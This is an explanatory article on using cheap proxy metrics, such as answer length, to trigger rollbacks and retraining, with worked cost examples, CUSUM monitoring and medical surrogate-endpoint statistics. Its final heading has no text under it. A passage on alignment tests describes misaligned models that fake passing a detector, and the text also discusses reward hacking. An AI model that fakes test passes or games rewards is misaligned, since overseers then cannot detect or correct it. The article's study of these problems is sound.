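# Proxy metrics as triggers for training interventions in machine learning

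## What is a trigger metric, and what does it replace?

A trigger metric is a quantity that developers can easily measure while a machine-learning model trains, and that they use to decide whether to change the training. It stands in for a measurement that they care about more but that is impractical to make as often, such as human ratings or the score on a long evaluation.

Developers watch a stand-in mostly because the measurement they care about is slow and expensive. Training consists of thousands of small updates, and a developer would like to know every hour or so whether the model is still improving, but measuring that directly may take days. Language models add a further difficulty because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

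### An invented run, and the words for describing it

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, in small steps. Usually each step lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The *learning rate* controls the size of the steps. The software periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model that developers can test or resume training from later. *Held-out data* are examples that developers keep out of training so that they can test the model on material it has not learned from. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models, and they count as separate observations.

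*Reinforcement learning* trains a model using scores instead of correct answers. The model tries something, receives a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In this setting the model is called a *policy*, because it assigns a probability to each action it might take. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, which for language models usually means one prompt and one answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer.

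Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions about home repairs. It starts from an existing language model and trains it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. Each step takes three minutes, so the run lasts 50 hours. The company wants answers that a competent person would find correct and useful, and only paid raters can judge that. Rating one checkpoint means reading 500 answers at $2 each, which costs $1,000 and takes two days. (This price is on the low side, since Lambert puts a single piece of human preference data at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.) Rating all 20 checkpoints would cost $20,000. Even if the company orders a rating at step 500, the result arrives about a day after the run ends.

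Meanwhile several statistics come free, or as good as free, at every step:

- the average score that the reward model gives;
- the average length of the answers, in words;
- the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one;
- the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the policy's outputs has moved from that of a reference model, here the model that the company started from.

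Most real runs of this kind also subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. The repair run, for simplicity, does without one.

### The four parts

The *target signal* is the quantity the developer cares about but which is expensive to measure, here the raters' average score. The *proxy metric* is the cheaper quantity the developer measures instead. Suppose the company picks answer length as its proxy because, in earlier runs, answers grew long and padded at about the time raters began to dislike them.

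A trigger metric is a proxy metric with a *trigger rule* attached. The rule starts an *intervention*, a deliberate change to training, when the metric meets a stated condition. The company's rule is to intervene if the average answer length stays above 300 words for 20 steps in a row. The company then goes back to the last checkpoint whose answers averaged under 250 words and resumes training with half the learning rate. If the average passes 300 words at step 601 and stays there, the rule fires at step 620, long before any rater could have reported a problem.

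The condition needs as much thought as the metric does. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system for a robot arm that learns by reinforcement while a human operator watches and takes over when an attempt is going nowhere. The operator's judgement of progress is the target signal. The proxy metric is a learned estimate, V, of how promising the current state of the attempt is. One could simply fire whenever V is low, but a robot arm often passes through low-value moments while it makes contact or adjusts its grip, and it needs no help then. Deng and colleagues therefore add up the shortfall in progress over the last K steps:

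R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ^i × [ε − (V_{t−i} − V_{t−i−1})], summing over i = 0 to K − 1

Here ε is how much value a healthy attempt gains per step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives older steps less weight. The factor 1 − V_t reduces the risk as the attempt nears success. A network predicts R_t, and another function maps the prediction to between 0 and 1. When the result reaches a fixed threshold, a recovery policy takes over the arm and steers it towards a state that helped an earlier attempt. This all happens within a single rollout, but it still counts as a change to training because the recovered attempts are added to the data from which the main policy learns.

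### Kinds of intervention

Developers can do quite different things when a rule fires.

- They can stop the run. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a system that searches for good model designs, a module fits a curve of the form a·t^(−b) + c to the loss every 30 seconds and extends it to the end of the run. If the forecast is worse than the best result on record by more than a set margin, the module aborts the run.
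- They can roll back. The controller in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) compares the measured effect of each proposed update with recent behaviour, and restores the earlier state when the two do not fit.
- They can change a setting. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a controller for an agent that must reach a goal without collisions. When training goes badly the controller can lower the learning rate, raise the penalty for collisions or tighten the limit on KL divergence.
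- They can filter data. The repair company might drop the questions that draw the most padded answers.
- They can ask a human. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, pairs symptoms on the dashboard with the first thing a person should check. If entropy collapses and then explodes, for example, the engineer looks at the entropy, the spread of the rewards and the length of the outputs.
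- They can retrain, which means throwing the model away and starting again with another seed, other data or another method.

The interventions in this list vary considerably in how much of the run they keep. *EAU* (2026), a system that trains agents together with simulated users and environments, separates interventions within a run from those between runs. Within a run, it swaps in a new reward or setting while training continues. Between runs, it uses observations from finished runs to revise the next run's set-up. It restarts after a failure that cannot be undone.

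No intervention should change how the developer measures the target signal. *AutoRL* (2026), a system of several AI agents that supervises reinforcement-learning runs, may change rewards, losses and data selection and repair faulty code, but it keeps the evaluation protocol fixed. It also compares later results with a reference from before the change. Without these two precautions, nobody could tell whether an intervention had helped. If the repair company told its raters to score long answers more leniently at the same time as the rollback, the scores from before and after would no longer be comparable.

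### Fixed schedules and proxy models

A fixed schedule changes training at preset steps, regardless of the metrics. For example, it might halve the learning rate at step 600 of every run, whereas a trigger would halve it when the model's answers grow too long.

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares a timer with a metric-based trigger, although it concerns a robot at work with frozen parameters rather than a model in training. The study sets a time limit for each task at 1.2 times the 75th percentile of the step at which successful attempts finish, with a minimum of 100 steps. The timer fires at that limit and uses no other information. The monitor uses the same limit, but fires only if the robot's motion collapses after it. Unlike the timer, the monitor therefore needs a reason to believe that collapsed motion means trouble. Any trigger in training needs the same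 kind of justification for its metric, and a schedule that needs no extra computation is a natural baseline.

A *proxy model*, which is different from a proxy metric, is a small model that developers train to choose settings for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case, in which a data team lacks the resources to train the full-size model on every candidate dataset, so it trains a small model on each and recommends the dataset that gives the best result. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a method called RegMix, which trains small models on a sample of data mixtures and fits a regression from the proportions in each mixture to the result. It then uses the regression to predict results for a large pool of untried mixtures and passes the best of them on to larger-scale training.

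Researchers using a proxy model choose a data mixture before the large run begins, assuming that a mixture that does relatively well at small scale will also do relatively well at large scale. With a trigger metric, they decide during the run, based on an assumption about how two quantities change together as it continues. Evidence for one assumption does little to support the other.

### Reporting, triggering and training

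Developers report proxy metrics, act on them, or train on them. They can easily shift from one use to another without noticing, because the metric looks the same in each. The uses differ in *optimisation pressure*, meaning any process, by gradient or selection, that favours models with a better value of the proxy metric.

Reporting a proxy does not optimize the model for it. If the repair company plots answer length but doesn't act on it, the run produces the same model as it would have without the plot. Reporting therefore needs only modest evidence, namely that length and rater scores moved together in comparable runs. Two statistics commonly measure this. *Pearson correlation* divides the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1 and reflects how closely the points follow a straight line. *Spearman correlation* applies the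 same formula to ranks, so it reflects only how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises. Suppose four checkpoints have average lengths of 200, 210, 230 and 400 words and rater scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4. The Spearman correlation is −1 because the score falls every time the length rises. The Pearson correlation is about −0.85 because the jump to 400 words keeps the points from lying on a straight line.

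Acting on the proxy adds some selection pressure, because the readings now determine which versions of the model are kept. Suppose the company rolls back three times and the fourth attempt stays under 300 words. That attempt may have fixed the padding, or its answers may be short but bad in some other way that the rule doesn't catch. Past correlation is therefore no longer enough. The company also needs to know that its threshold separates good stretches of training from bad ones, and that rater scores, not only length, recover after the intervention.

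Training on the proxy applies the most pressure, since every update pushes the parameters towards a better value. The reward model's score is in this position in the repair run. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, write the gap between the true objective r\* and the proxy reward r̃, for a prompt x and an output y, as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y). Training raises r̃ by whatever route is available, including outputs on which r\* falls. A developer who trains on a proxy therefore needs evidence that it holds up on outputs unlike any that the model produced when the developer checked it, which is much harder to get. (Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.)

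The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that acting on a proxy differs in kind from training on it. In its example, 10 of 100 models come out aligned and 90 misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from what their developers intended. 90% of the aligned models pass a test that 90% of the misaligned ones fail. A developer who trains one model after another and keeps the first to pass is drawing from 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models, so the chance of keeping an aligned one is 50%. The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the loss. If every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in parameter space that is just as misaligned but passes, training will probably drift to that neighbour, and the chance will stay near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the post presents the 10% as a judgement about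 how training would behave.

The example probably makes triggers look more effective than they would be in practice. It assumes that each new model is an independent draw, but developers normally use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, as the post acknowledges. A commenter added that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, in which case training another model helps less.

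Training on a proxy can also come out ahead. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, sets out the comparison in terms of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) ÷ P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In the example, the bracket equals 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9. Training on the test tends to push the bracket towards 1, the value for a test that no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. But it may also improve the starting odds, particularly if it happens early, while the model is still too weak to fake a pass. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to, say, 60%, then even with a worthless test the developer would have a 60% chance of ending up with an aligned model, compared with 50% under the original method. The original method also requires more training runs. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so a developer who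 waits for a pass trains between five and six models on average. That may be acceptable for a 50-hour run, but it is infeasible for most very large ones.

The pressure a trigger applies therefore depends on what the developer does after it fires. A single rollback in the repair run's 1,000 steps leaves answer length nearly as informative as before. If the rule fires every 50 steps and an automatic tuner keeps adjusting the settings until the rule stops firing, the tuner is optimising answer length, even though the reward has no length term.

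## When is it worth acting on the cheap signal?

Acting on a trigger is worthwhile when the losses it prevents outweigh those caused by unnecessary interventions. To judge this, a developer needs rough estimates of a few such losses.

### The cost rule

Suppose the repair company's answer-length rule has just fired. A *false alarm* is when a trigger fires though nothing is wrong. It would lead to a needless rollback, costing the company perhaps $600 in discarded training steps and the time to repeat them. A *miss* is when something is wrong but the trigger doesn't fire. The answers would keep getting worse until the end of the run, and the company would lose, say, $3,600 in compute and staff time. A late alarm saves only part of that $3,600. The company can also pay $1,000 for the expensive measurement, a rating of 500 answers, before deciding what to do.

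Leave the rating aside for now. Let p be the probability that the run is in trouble, given that the alarm has fired. Let C be the cost of a needless intervention ($600). Let L be the loss that an intervention avoids when the trouble is real, after subtracting the intervention's own cost ($3,600 − $600 = $3,000). Rolling back gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so the company should roll back when

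p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

The threshold here is 600 ÷ 3,600, or about 16.7%. The company should therefore roll back whenever the chance of a real problem is higher than that, even if the alarm is probably false.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a shorter version of the rule for models already in use: retrain when P(shift) > churn cost ÷ bias cost. P(shift) is the probability that the process generating the data has changed. Churn cost covers the compute, deployment risk and possible regressions of a needless retrain, and bias cost is the error that builds up while a stale model stays in place. In the repair run, the churn cost is $600 and the bias cost is $3,600, so both rules give a threshold of one in six.

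If the alarm comes when half the damage is already done, a rollback can save only $1,800, or $1,200 after its own $600 cost, and the threshold rises to 600 ÷ 1,800, or one in three. A late alarm must therefore be twice as likely to be right as an early one to justify the same rollback. A rollback that fixes the problem only half the time raises the threshold by the same amount. This is why developers value *lead time*, the number of training steps between the trigger firing and the harm appearing in the target signal.

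### When trouble is rare

The value of p can differ greatly from the trigger's detection rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the run is in trouble at 1% of checks, and the rule fires at 90% of the troubled checks and 5% of the healthy ones. Out of 10,000 checks, 100 are troubled and produce 90 alarms, while 9,900 are healthy and produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so p is about 15.4%.

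That is just below the threshold. Rolling back at every alarm would save the company 90 × $3,000 = $270,000 but waste 495 × $600 = $297,000, so the company would lose $27,000 by using a detector that sounds quite good.

If the rule caught every troubled check, p would rise only to 16.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise p to 47.6%, because healthy checks are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

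The developer can also account for trouble being more likely at some times than at others. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* suggests raising the prior probability of a shift in turbulent periods, such as after a product launch or a price change, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet ones. In a training run, the steps just after a change of data or learning rate might be a turbulent period. If trouble is present at 5% of the checks in those steps, the same alarm is real 48.6% of the time, which easily justifies a rollback.

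### Repeated looks and the CUSUM rule

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to each check, and a run contains many checks. If a healthy run has 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, and the average run would set off five. Readings from neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so real false alarms come in clumps and the exact figure will differ, but the chance of a false alarm over a whole run is still higher than 5%.

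One could hold the rate for the whole run at 5% by allowing only 0.05% per check. The limit would then have to sit so far from normal readings that a modest but lasting change would rarely cross it. A better remedy is to accumulate evidence over several checks. The *cumulative-sum rule*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with a single running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

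Here x_t is the reading at check t and μ is its healthy average. Subtracting the allowance k at every check lets the total fall back under ordinary noise, though never below zero. A reading above μ + k raises the total. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give the best k as half the shift one wants to detect. This choice detects that shift soonest among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. A common default is half a standard deviation, which targets a shift of one standard deviation.

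Suppose healthy answers in the repair run average 220 words, with a standard deviation of 20 words from check to check. The company wants to catch a rise of 20 words, so it sets k at 10 and h at 80. Each check adds the average length minus 230 to the running sum. The answers start to lengthen at check 5.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
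| Average length | 225 | 238 | 214 | 221 | 246 | 235 | 252 | 228 | 249 | 257 |
| Running total S | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 21 | 43 | 41 | 60 | 87 |

The rule fires at check 10, though no single reading was unusual. Even the highest, 257, is less than two standard deviations above the healthy average. The company's original limit of 300 words would never have triggered.

If readings are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 healthy checks and detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 8 checks on average. A limit on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 checks to detect that rise. Raising h to 100 words increases the average gap between false alarms to about 940 checks, so a healthy run of 100 checks has roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm, but detection takes about two checks longer.

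Training rarely satisfies those assumptions. Successive readings are correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts, and many metrics move steadily even in a healthy run. A developer can take μ from the same step of earlier healthy runs instead of using one constant, and choose h by replaying the rule on those runs.

### Letting the alarm call for a measurement

After an alarm, the company could also pay raters to check whether the trouble is real before deciding whether to roll back. At p = 15.4%, rolling back without this check loses about $46 on average compared with carrying on. If the raters were always right, the company would roll back only when the trouble was real, and it would gain an average of 0.154 × $3,000, or about $460, minus the price of the rating. In general, a perfectly reliable check is worth at most the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × C.

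The full rating, at $1,000, is too expensive. Rating 100 answers costs $200 and is worth it if 100 answers are enough to tell whether to roll back. Over 10,000 checks, the company would then spend 585 × $200 = $117,000 on ratings and save $270,000. Rating 100 answers at every check would cost $2 million. The cheap metric is therefore useful for deciding when to pay for ratings, even though it is too unreliable to justify a rollback by itself.

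The rating must also arrive in time. If it takes ten hours, the run advances 200 steps in the meantime, and the company can avoid less of the loss. The company could pause the run while it waits, but then it pays for idle machines.

Statisticians have used this design for a long time. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure that samples a process at a constant rate and feeds the data to a CUSUM. An alarm does not stop the process. It starts sampling at the fastest possible rate, which continues until the alarm subsides or someone stops the process. (A later section describes two-stage monitoring at OpenAI.)

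### Why some measurements should be random

A company that rates answers only after an alarm can never discover the problems the alarm misses. In the example, 9,415 of the 10,000 checks raise no alarm, and 10 of those miss a real problem. If 1,000 of them did, the company's records would still show 585 alarms, 90 of them real, so it could calculate how often its alarms are correct but not how many problems they miss.

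The remedy is to rate a random sample of the checkpoints that the proxy did not flag. Suppose the company rates 2% of them, about 188, for roughly $38,000. Each troubled checkpoint in the sample represents about 50 among all the unflagged checkpoints. If the company finds 4, the best estimate is that the proxy missed 200 and caught 90 out of 290, a detection rate of 31% instead of the 90% the company had assumed.

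Even if all 188 ratings are clean, the true share of troubled checkpoints could still be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 150 misses. An audit of this size can show that a trigger has stopped working, but it is too small to confirm that a trigger works well.

Small audits also make poor triggers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a loop that audited about 25 items per time window and retrained the model only when it estimated the probability of a broken reliability promise at 99% or more. On streams where nothing changed, or where the language changed but did little harm to the model, the loop had the lowest average cost of nine methods because it avoided pointless retraining, whereas periodic retraining acted three times. Where the change did damage the model, the loop reacted late and too little, because 25 items seldom provide 99% certainty. The methods that did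 best on those streams adjusted only the decision threshold.

### Correcting a cheap average

Randomly chosen ratings can also correct the cheap signal itself. Suppose the company has another language model, a *judge*, score answers on the raters' scale of 1 to 10. The judge costs almost nothing, but it may be too generous, and averaging more of its scores won't remove the bias. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic build on *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos and others had introduced earlier that year for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Its estimate of an average is

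estimate = (average judge score on n unrated answers) + (average of human score minus judge score on m rated answers)

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Suppose the judge's scores average 7.4 on 2,000 answers from one checkpoint. On another 100 answers from the same checkpoint, the judge's scores average 7.2 and the raters' scores average 6.5. The judge scores 0.7 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.7 = 6.7.

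The raters' 6.5 is also unbiased, but using the judge scores as well makes the estimate more precise. If human and judge scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.20 with the ratings alone to about 0.13. The company would need about 220 ratings instead of 100 to match that without the judge.

If the correlation is only 0.3, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the standard error rises to 0.24. *PPI++* deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimator in a form that makes the weight easy to see:

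estimate(λ) = average human score + λ × (average judge score on the n unrated answers − average judge score on the m rated answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Any λ chosen without looking at the human scores leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the product of (1 + m/n) and the variance of the judge's scores. For the weak judge, this λ is about 0.29 and gives a standard error of 0.19, slightly lower than without a judge. *PPI++* estimates the best λ from the data, so a poor judge does little harm.

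All of this depends on the rated answers being a random sample of the answers the company wants to know about. Ratings collected only after alarms would measure the judge's bias on suspicious checkpoints. The correction is also specific to the checkpoint it came from. A judge that overrates answers by 0.7 points at step 200 may overrate them by 2 points at step 800, when the model has learned to write answers that judges score highly.

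### Changed data and unchanged accuracy

Several recent studies quantify the costs of a related decision, when to retrain a model that is already in use. The target signal is accuracy on current cases, but measuring it requires correct labels, which often arrive late or for only a few cases. Teams can compare current inputs with the training data at any time, so many watch for *drift*, a change in the data, and retrain when a statistical test detects it.

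Whether drift matters depends on what has changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) distinguishes real concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input, from covariate drift, a change only in which inputs arrive. Suppose the repair chatbot answers 90% of both boiler and paint questions correctly. When winter raises the share of boiler questions from 20% to 60%, a test on the inputs will detect a large shift, but accuracy will stay at 90%. If the chatbot were right on only 70% of boiler questions, the same shift would lower accuracy from 86% to 78%. Accuracy can also fall without any shift in inputs, for example if a new building code makes old answers wrong.

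In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined real fraud data covering 590,000 card and online transactions with 428 features each. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 features had shifted at p < 0.001, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. With so many records, a test will detect differences far too small to matter, so a very low p-value is poor evidence that retraining would be worthwhile.

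Data corruption can also make retraining the wrong response. If a faulty upstream system sends wrong values, the model's errors rise just as they do under real drift, but retraining would fit the model to the bad data. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore treat adapting to corruption as an error and include rollback among the possible responses.

### Forecasting whether a retrain will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, leave out the question of whether the data have changed and minimise total cost instead. Time runs in periods, from 1 to T, and at each one the team either retrains or keeps the current model. The cost of a schedule is

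cost = α × (number of retrains) + Σ (error rate of the model in use at time t), summing over t = 1 to T

The parameter α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. At α = 0.9, a retrain has to lower the sum of the per-period error rates by 0.9 to break even, for example by raising accuracy by 15 percentage points for six periods.

Regol and colleagues also prove that if models trained on successive datasets never differ in error rate by more than D on the same data, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/D) retrains. With T = 12, α = 0.9 and D = 0.02, that allows at most 5. If D is 0.005 instead, the bound is negative, so the best schedule has no retrains.

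Choosing a retraining schedule requires future error rates, including those of models that haven't been trained yet. The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) predicts them by linear regression from when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between those times, and summary statistics of the data shift. It turns each prediction into a probability distribution and uses these to calculate the distribution of total cost for retraining now and for waiting. It retrains if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining now. Each new period adds data to the regression.

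They tested UPF on five real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays, Yelp reviews, game critiques and wildlife photographs) and two synthetic ones. The competitors included three drift detectors and CARA, an earlier method that also takes retraining cost into account. An oracle that knew all future error rates showed the lowest cost possible. The electricity results include one case where retraining was expensive and one where it was cheap:

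| Method | Retrains, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 | Retrains, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (drift detector, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Oracle | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and signals a change when two parts of the window differ by more than chance would explain. It retrained once on average whether retraining was expensive or cheap, because its test doesn't depend on the cost of retraining. UPF almost stopped retraining when it was expensive and retrained more when it was cheap, though still less than half as much as the oracle.

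Averaged over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On flight delays, CARA's cost was slightly but significantly lower (2.275 against 2.287), so the paper's claim that UPF consistently outperforms the alternatives is a little overstated. UPF's margin over the best competitor also varied a lot, from 3.05 against 3.74 on the wildlife photographs, though with only three trials, to 0.1293 against 0.1294 on the Yelp reviews.

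The method requires only a rough value of α and some records of past performance, according to *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary by Cash App, the payments company whose risk team helped develop the method. Regol and colleagues plotted the effect of a wrong α on only one dataset, where the value had to be far off before the cost rose by more than 1%.

### Triggers against a timetable

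A forecast still has to beat a timetable, and Dasari's results suggest that ordinary triggers often don't. He compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs. One retrained at regular intervals, one retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one used ADWIN on the errors. Each had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. On the synthetic data, the correct answers changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases. Accuracy after the change, for models that stayed frozen between retrains, was as follows:

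| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Regular retraining clearly outperformed the triggers under abrupt and gradual change. The triggers did better under recurring change, but the difference between the threshold trigger and regular retraining was not statistically significant.

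Both triggers used the model's actual errors, which Dasari assumed were known at once, so this was the fault of the trigger rules and not of a bad proxy. When new models took effect quickly, the error-threshold policy used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and had none left afterwards. Its limit was a 27% error rate, and the normal rate was about 24%. Over a window of 200 cases, sampling noise alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the limit was only about one standard deviation above normal, and the policy checked it thousands of times. Slower deployment raised the policy's accuracy after an abrupt change, from 49.3% to 71.7%, because no new retrain could start while another was under way, so some of the budget was left. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget under gradual change.

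When the model also learned a little from every new case, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter, even when one of the policies was never to retrain. Dasari used a linear classifier throughout, and large neural networks may behave differently.

Sadeghian and colleagues show that the ranking of retraining policies depends strongly on how heavily a retrain is penalized relative to a prediction error. They ran several policies on 13 data streams and counted each retrain as equivalent to ρ wrong predictions. At ρ = 1, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain on a schedule or to retrain whenever ADWIN fired. Needless retrains carried almost no penalty, so avoiding them gained little. At ρ = 200, scheduled retraining fell from first to fifth of six policies by average rank.

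Their own policy retrains only if a detector fires, enough labels are available and accuracy has measurably dropped. It then tries the new model on part of the traffic and rolls back if the model does worse. On streams with a known date of change, it retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained whenever ADWIN fired. Yet it scored lower overall on most of those streams, because the safeguards also delayed retrains that the model needed. The policies that simply retrained did better even on a stream they built to show the value of rollback, where the corruption was subtle enough to get past a filter.

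One of the competitors applies the cost rule almost directly. It retrains after an ADWIN alarm only if Δ × H ≥ ρ, where Δ is the measured drop in accuracy and H is the number of predictions the new model will probably serve before the next alarm. If accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points and the new model will serve 5,000 predictions, retraining can prevent about 100 errors, so the rule allows it if ρ is at most 100.

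## What evidence would justify the substitution?

The cost rule depends on the probability that an alarm is real and the loss that an intervention avoids. A developer has to estimate both from evidence about how the proxy and the target are related, and some kinds of evidence support much stronger conclusions than others. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem the longest. A heart drug is meant to prevent deaths, but counting deaths takes years and thousands of patients, whereas blood pressure responds within weeks. Researchers therefore often use blood pressure as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients, which is called the *true endpoint*.

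### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s, researchers often accepted a measurement as a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

He then turned the definition into conditions that researchers could check. Let x be the treatment a patient receives, and S the record of that patient's surrogate readings up to time t. Let λ be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions are:

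- λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S). Among patients with the same surrogate readings, the death rate is the same under every treatment.
- λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The readings carry some information about the risk of death.
- E[λ(t | S) | x] ≠ E[λ(t | S)], where E is an average over patients. When a treatment changes the readings, the changes do not cancel out and leave the average risk where it was.

The most important requirement is that the death rate be independent of treatment, given the surrogate. The death rate under treatment x is the average of λ(t | S, x) over the surrogate readings that x produces. If the requirement holds, λ does not depend on x, so a treatment can change the death rate only by changing the readings.

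Prentice used breast screening to show how hard this requirement is to meet. Researchers wanted to compare screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. For this substitution to be valid, women without an advanced cancer would need to have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they attended screening, so "advanced" would have to cover nearly every dangerous cancer. The risk would also have to be the same in both groups for women with an advanced cancer, which requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include cancers that screening makes easier to cure.

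The criteria also apply only to the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but Prentice thought it unlikely to suit a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism.

### From one trial to many

Few surrogates capture the whole effect of a treatment, and it is hard to prove that any particular one does. Prentice suggested fitting a model of the death rate that includes both the surrogate and the treatment, then testing whether the treatment terms are zero. A small trial will often find no significant treatment term even if one exists, so the test can rule out a surrogate but cannot confirm one. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (2020) gives low statistical power as the main reason validation within one trial is difficult. Fleming and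 DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that several HIV trials had already shown that counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys, do not capture the whole effect of treatment.

The conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only if both endpoints are binary (Molenberghs, 2002), and most quantities of interest in training, such as rater scores and answer lengths, are not binary. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggested that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measurement could qualify as a surrogate.

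Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with two strengths of association. In trial i, patient j receives either the treatment (Z = 1) or the control (Z = 0). In its simplest form, the model for the surrogate S and the true endpoint T is

S_ij = a_i + α_i × Z_ij + error

T_ij = b_i + β_i × Z_ij + error

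Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is its effect on the true endpoint. *Individual-level association* is the correlation between the two errors. It is high if patients whose surrogate is better than usual for their trial and treatment also tend to have better outcomes. *Trial-level association* measures how well α_i predicts β_i across trials, usually by R², the share of the variation in β_i that α_i accounts for. It takes many trials to show whether the relation between the two effects holds from one trial to another, because each trial yields only one pair of effects.

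The two associations can have opposite signs. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes a trial of 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease. They received either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Across both groups, each 10-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, probably in part by causing blood clots. Doctors who chose a dose from the correlation alone would therefore have chosen the more harmful one, however precisely the correlation had been measured.

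Some surrogates do well at the trial level. Fleming and Powers cite an overview of blood-pressure trials with 500,000 patients, which examined each class of drug separately in case their side effects differed. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a weaker result for checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. The correlation between effects on survival without tumour growth and effects on overall survival is only 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). Even with data from many trials, researchers could not tell whether this surrogate was nearly useless or fairly good.

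### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

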